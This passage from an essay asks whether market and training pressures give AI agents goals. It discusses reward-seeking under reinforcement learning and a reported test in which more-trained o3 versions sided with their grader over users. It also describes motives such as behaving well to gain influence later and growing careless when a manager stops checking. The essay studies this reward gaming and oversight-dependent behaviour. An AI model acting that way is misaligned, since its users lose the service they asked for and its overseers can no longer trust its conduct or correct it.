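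Krueger and Shah also disagreed about how much a system's danger depends on its rationality. Krueger argued that a system could be dangerous without being very rational. A hypothetical machine that could turn any matter into a copy of itself within a minute would probably consume the Earth in less than a day. Shah answered that developers are trying to make AI systems intelligent, not to make them replicate quickly, so it is more useful to worry about intelligence. Krueger replied that intelligence has many parts, and that a system could outmaneuver people by excelling at some of them while remaining less rational than people overall.

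In one of Krueger's examples, a system always plans exactly a million years ahead. Each day it begins to care about a day it ignored before, so it may abandon earlier plans. It isn't fully coherent over time, but it could still be extremely good at getting what it currently wants.

### When a goal would pay

Having a goal helps an agent most when its rules don't fit the situation, so selection can favor a goal only if such situations are common or costly enough. The agent also has to calculate how to achieve the goal, which takes time and money.

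Suppose the shops from the markup example could earn at most $1,000 a week, whether the elasticity is 5 or 3. A shop that always adds 25% earns $1,000 when the elasticity is 5 and $864 when it is 3. If calculating the best price costs $50 a week, it is more profitable than always adding 25% only if the elasticity is 3 in more than 37% of weeks. A shop that adds 25% when the elasticity is 5 and 50% when it is 3 would earn $50 more than the calculating shop every week, as long as it could tell the two conditions apart for free. Calculation would be more profitable than using these two rules if the elasticity often fell to 2, where the better of the two earns only $889, or kept taking values for which no shop had a rule.

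AI agents also use resources when they calculate. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, selection removed the prompts that told agents to work through each step, even though agents with those prompts gave more correct answers. Long tasks make planning more valuable when the best next step depends on a combination of earlier events. For instance, if a flight is late, the hotel is nonrefundable and the meeting has moved online, the best choice may be to cancel the trip, even though separate rules about flights, hotels and meetings would not lead to that choice.

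Research on training gives some reason to think that variety favors general strategies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. This kind of training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many environments. One is *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about how to get a high score and then does that.

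Suppose a developer can give an agent only 10,000 practice tasks. If the tasks are all of one kind, training has 10,000 chances to improve a trick that works only for that kind. If there are ten tasks of each of 1,000 kinds, training has only ten chances to improve each such trick, but still has 10,000 chances to improve a strategy that works for every kind.

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, explores a simple model of this competition. A model can learn to do each task either directly or by reasoning about reward, and with enough training either method can become perfect. Three things help reward-seeking win:

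- **A head start in skill.** Reasoning about reward already works better than the direct method when training begins.
- **Faster learning.** It improves more with each attempt.
- **Transfer.** Practice in one environment also helps in others.

With enough training environments, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at the start. In the simulations, each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking multiplies the number of environments required by roughly the same factor. This result depends on reward-seeking giving an average advantage in skill and transferring at least as well as the direct skills. In a single environment, training may instead produce something close to a table of good actions.

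A reader objected that the model should account for the extra effort of reasoning about reward. If an agent has to learn the direct skill anyway to act on that reasoning, it might do better to skip the reasoning and keep improving the skill. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic works across many environments, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. So even if a variety of environments favors general strategies, many of them need not be goals. For example, checking the total before paying an invoice is useful in almost any office job, and an agent can learn to do this by following a rule.

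These results concern training rather than markets. A model that thousands of businesses rent faces many kinds of tasks, but each business sees only a few of them. Markets may have more influence through developers, who have reason to train on varied tasks because their customers' tasks vary. If varied training then produced goals, they would be an indirect result of what customers pay for. Neither Apollo Research nor the essay tests this connection.

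### Which goal it would be

Even if an agent has a goal, its success doesn't show which one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the principle that an AI system will tend to have patterns of thought that cause behavior which preserves those patterns. Several kinds of motivation can produce such behavior. A system may want to score well, it may want something else and behave well to gain influence later, or it may have a mix of motives that together happen to produce good scores.

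Three purchasing agents might all pay up to $40 to save an hour for different reasons. One cares about the staff's time, one wants the approval of the manager who reviews its purchases, and one has separate rules for flights and printers. They are equally profitable while the manager checks every purchase. If she stops checking, the agent that wants approval may become careless. If the office asks for catering, the agent with two rules has no rule to apply. A follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, makes the general point that the same behavior in training can lead to radically different results in use, depending on the motive behind it. It also concedes that an AI system may reflect on its motives and change them, an important influence that the model leaves out.

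*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a different source of consistent behavior. On this account, a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of characters from text, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. An agent might then spend money carefully because a careful assistant would. Its consistency would come from the character, so a prompt that brought out a different character might change how it spends.

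Researchers can try to distinguish such motives by testing a model in situations where the motives would lead to different actions. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then tested whom it tried to please. Versions with more training sided with the grader more often. This is better evidence of a motive than a high score, because a model that simply did its tasks well would have had no reason to favor the grader more as training continued.

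The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. One failed replication, done during a training course, doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests that training for high scores doesn't always teach a model to please its grader.

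A developer could run a similar test on a purchasing agent by teaching one copy that the manager who reviews purchases prefers cheap flights while the staff prefer short ones, and teaching another copy the reverse. An agent that wants the manager's approval should buy cheap flights in the first case and short ones in the second, and an agent that cares about the staff should do the opposite. If both copies buy the same flights, the agent may just be following a rule about flights.
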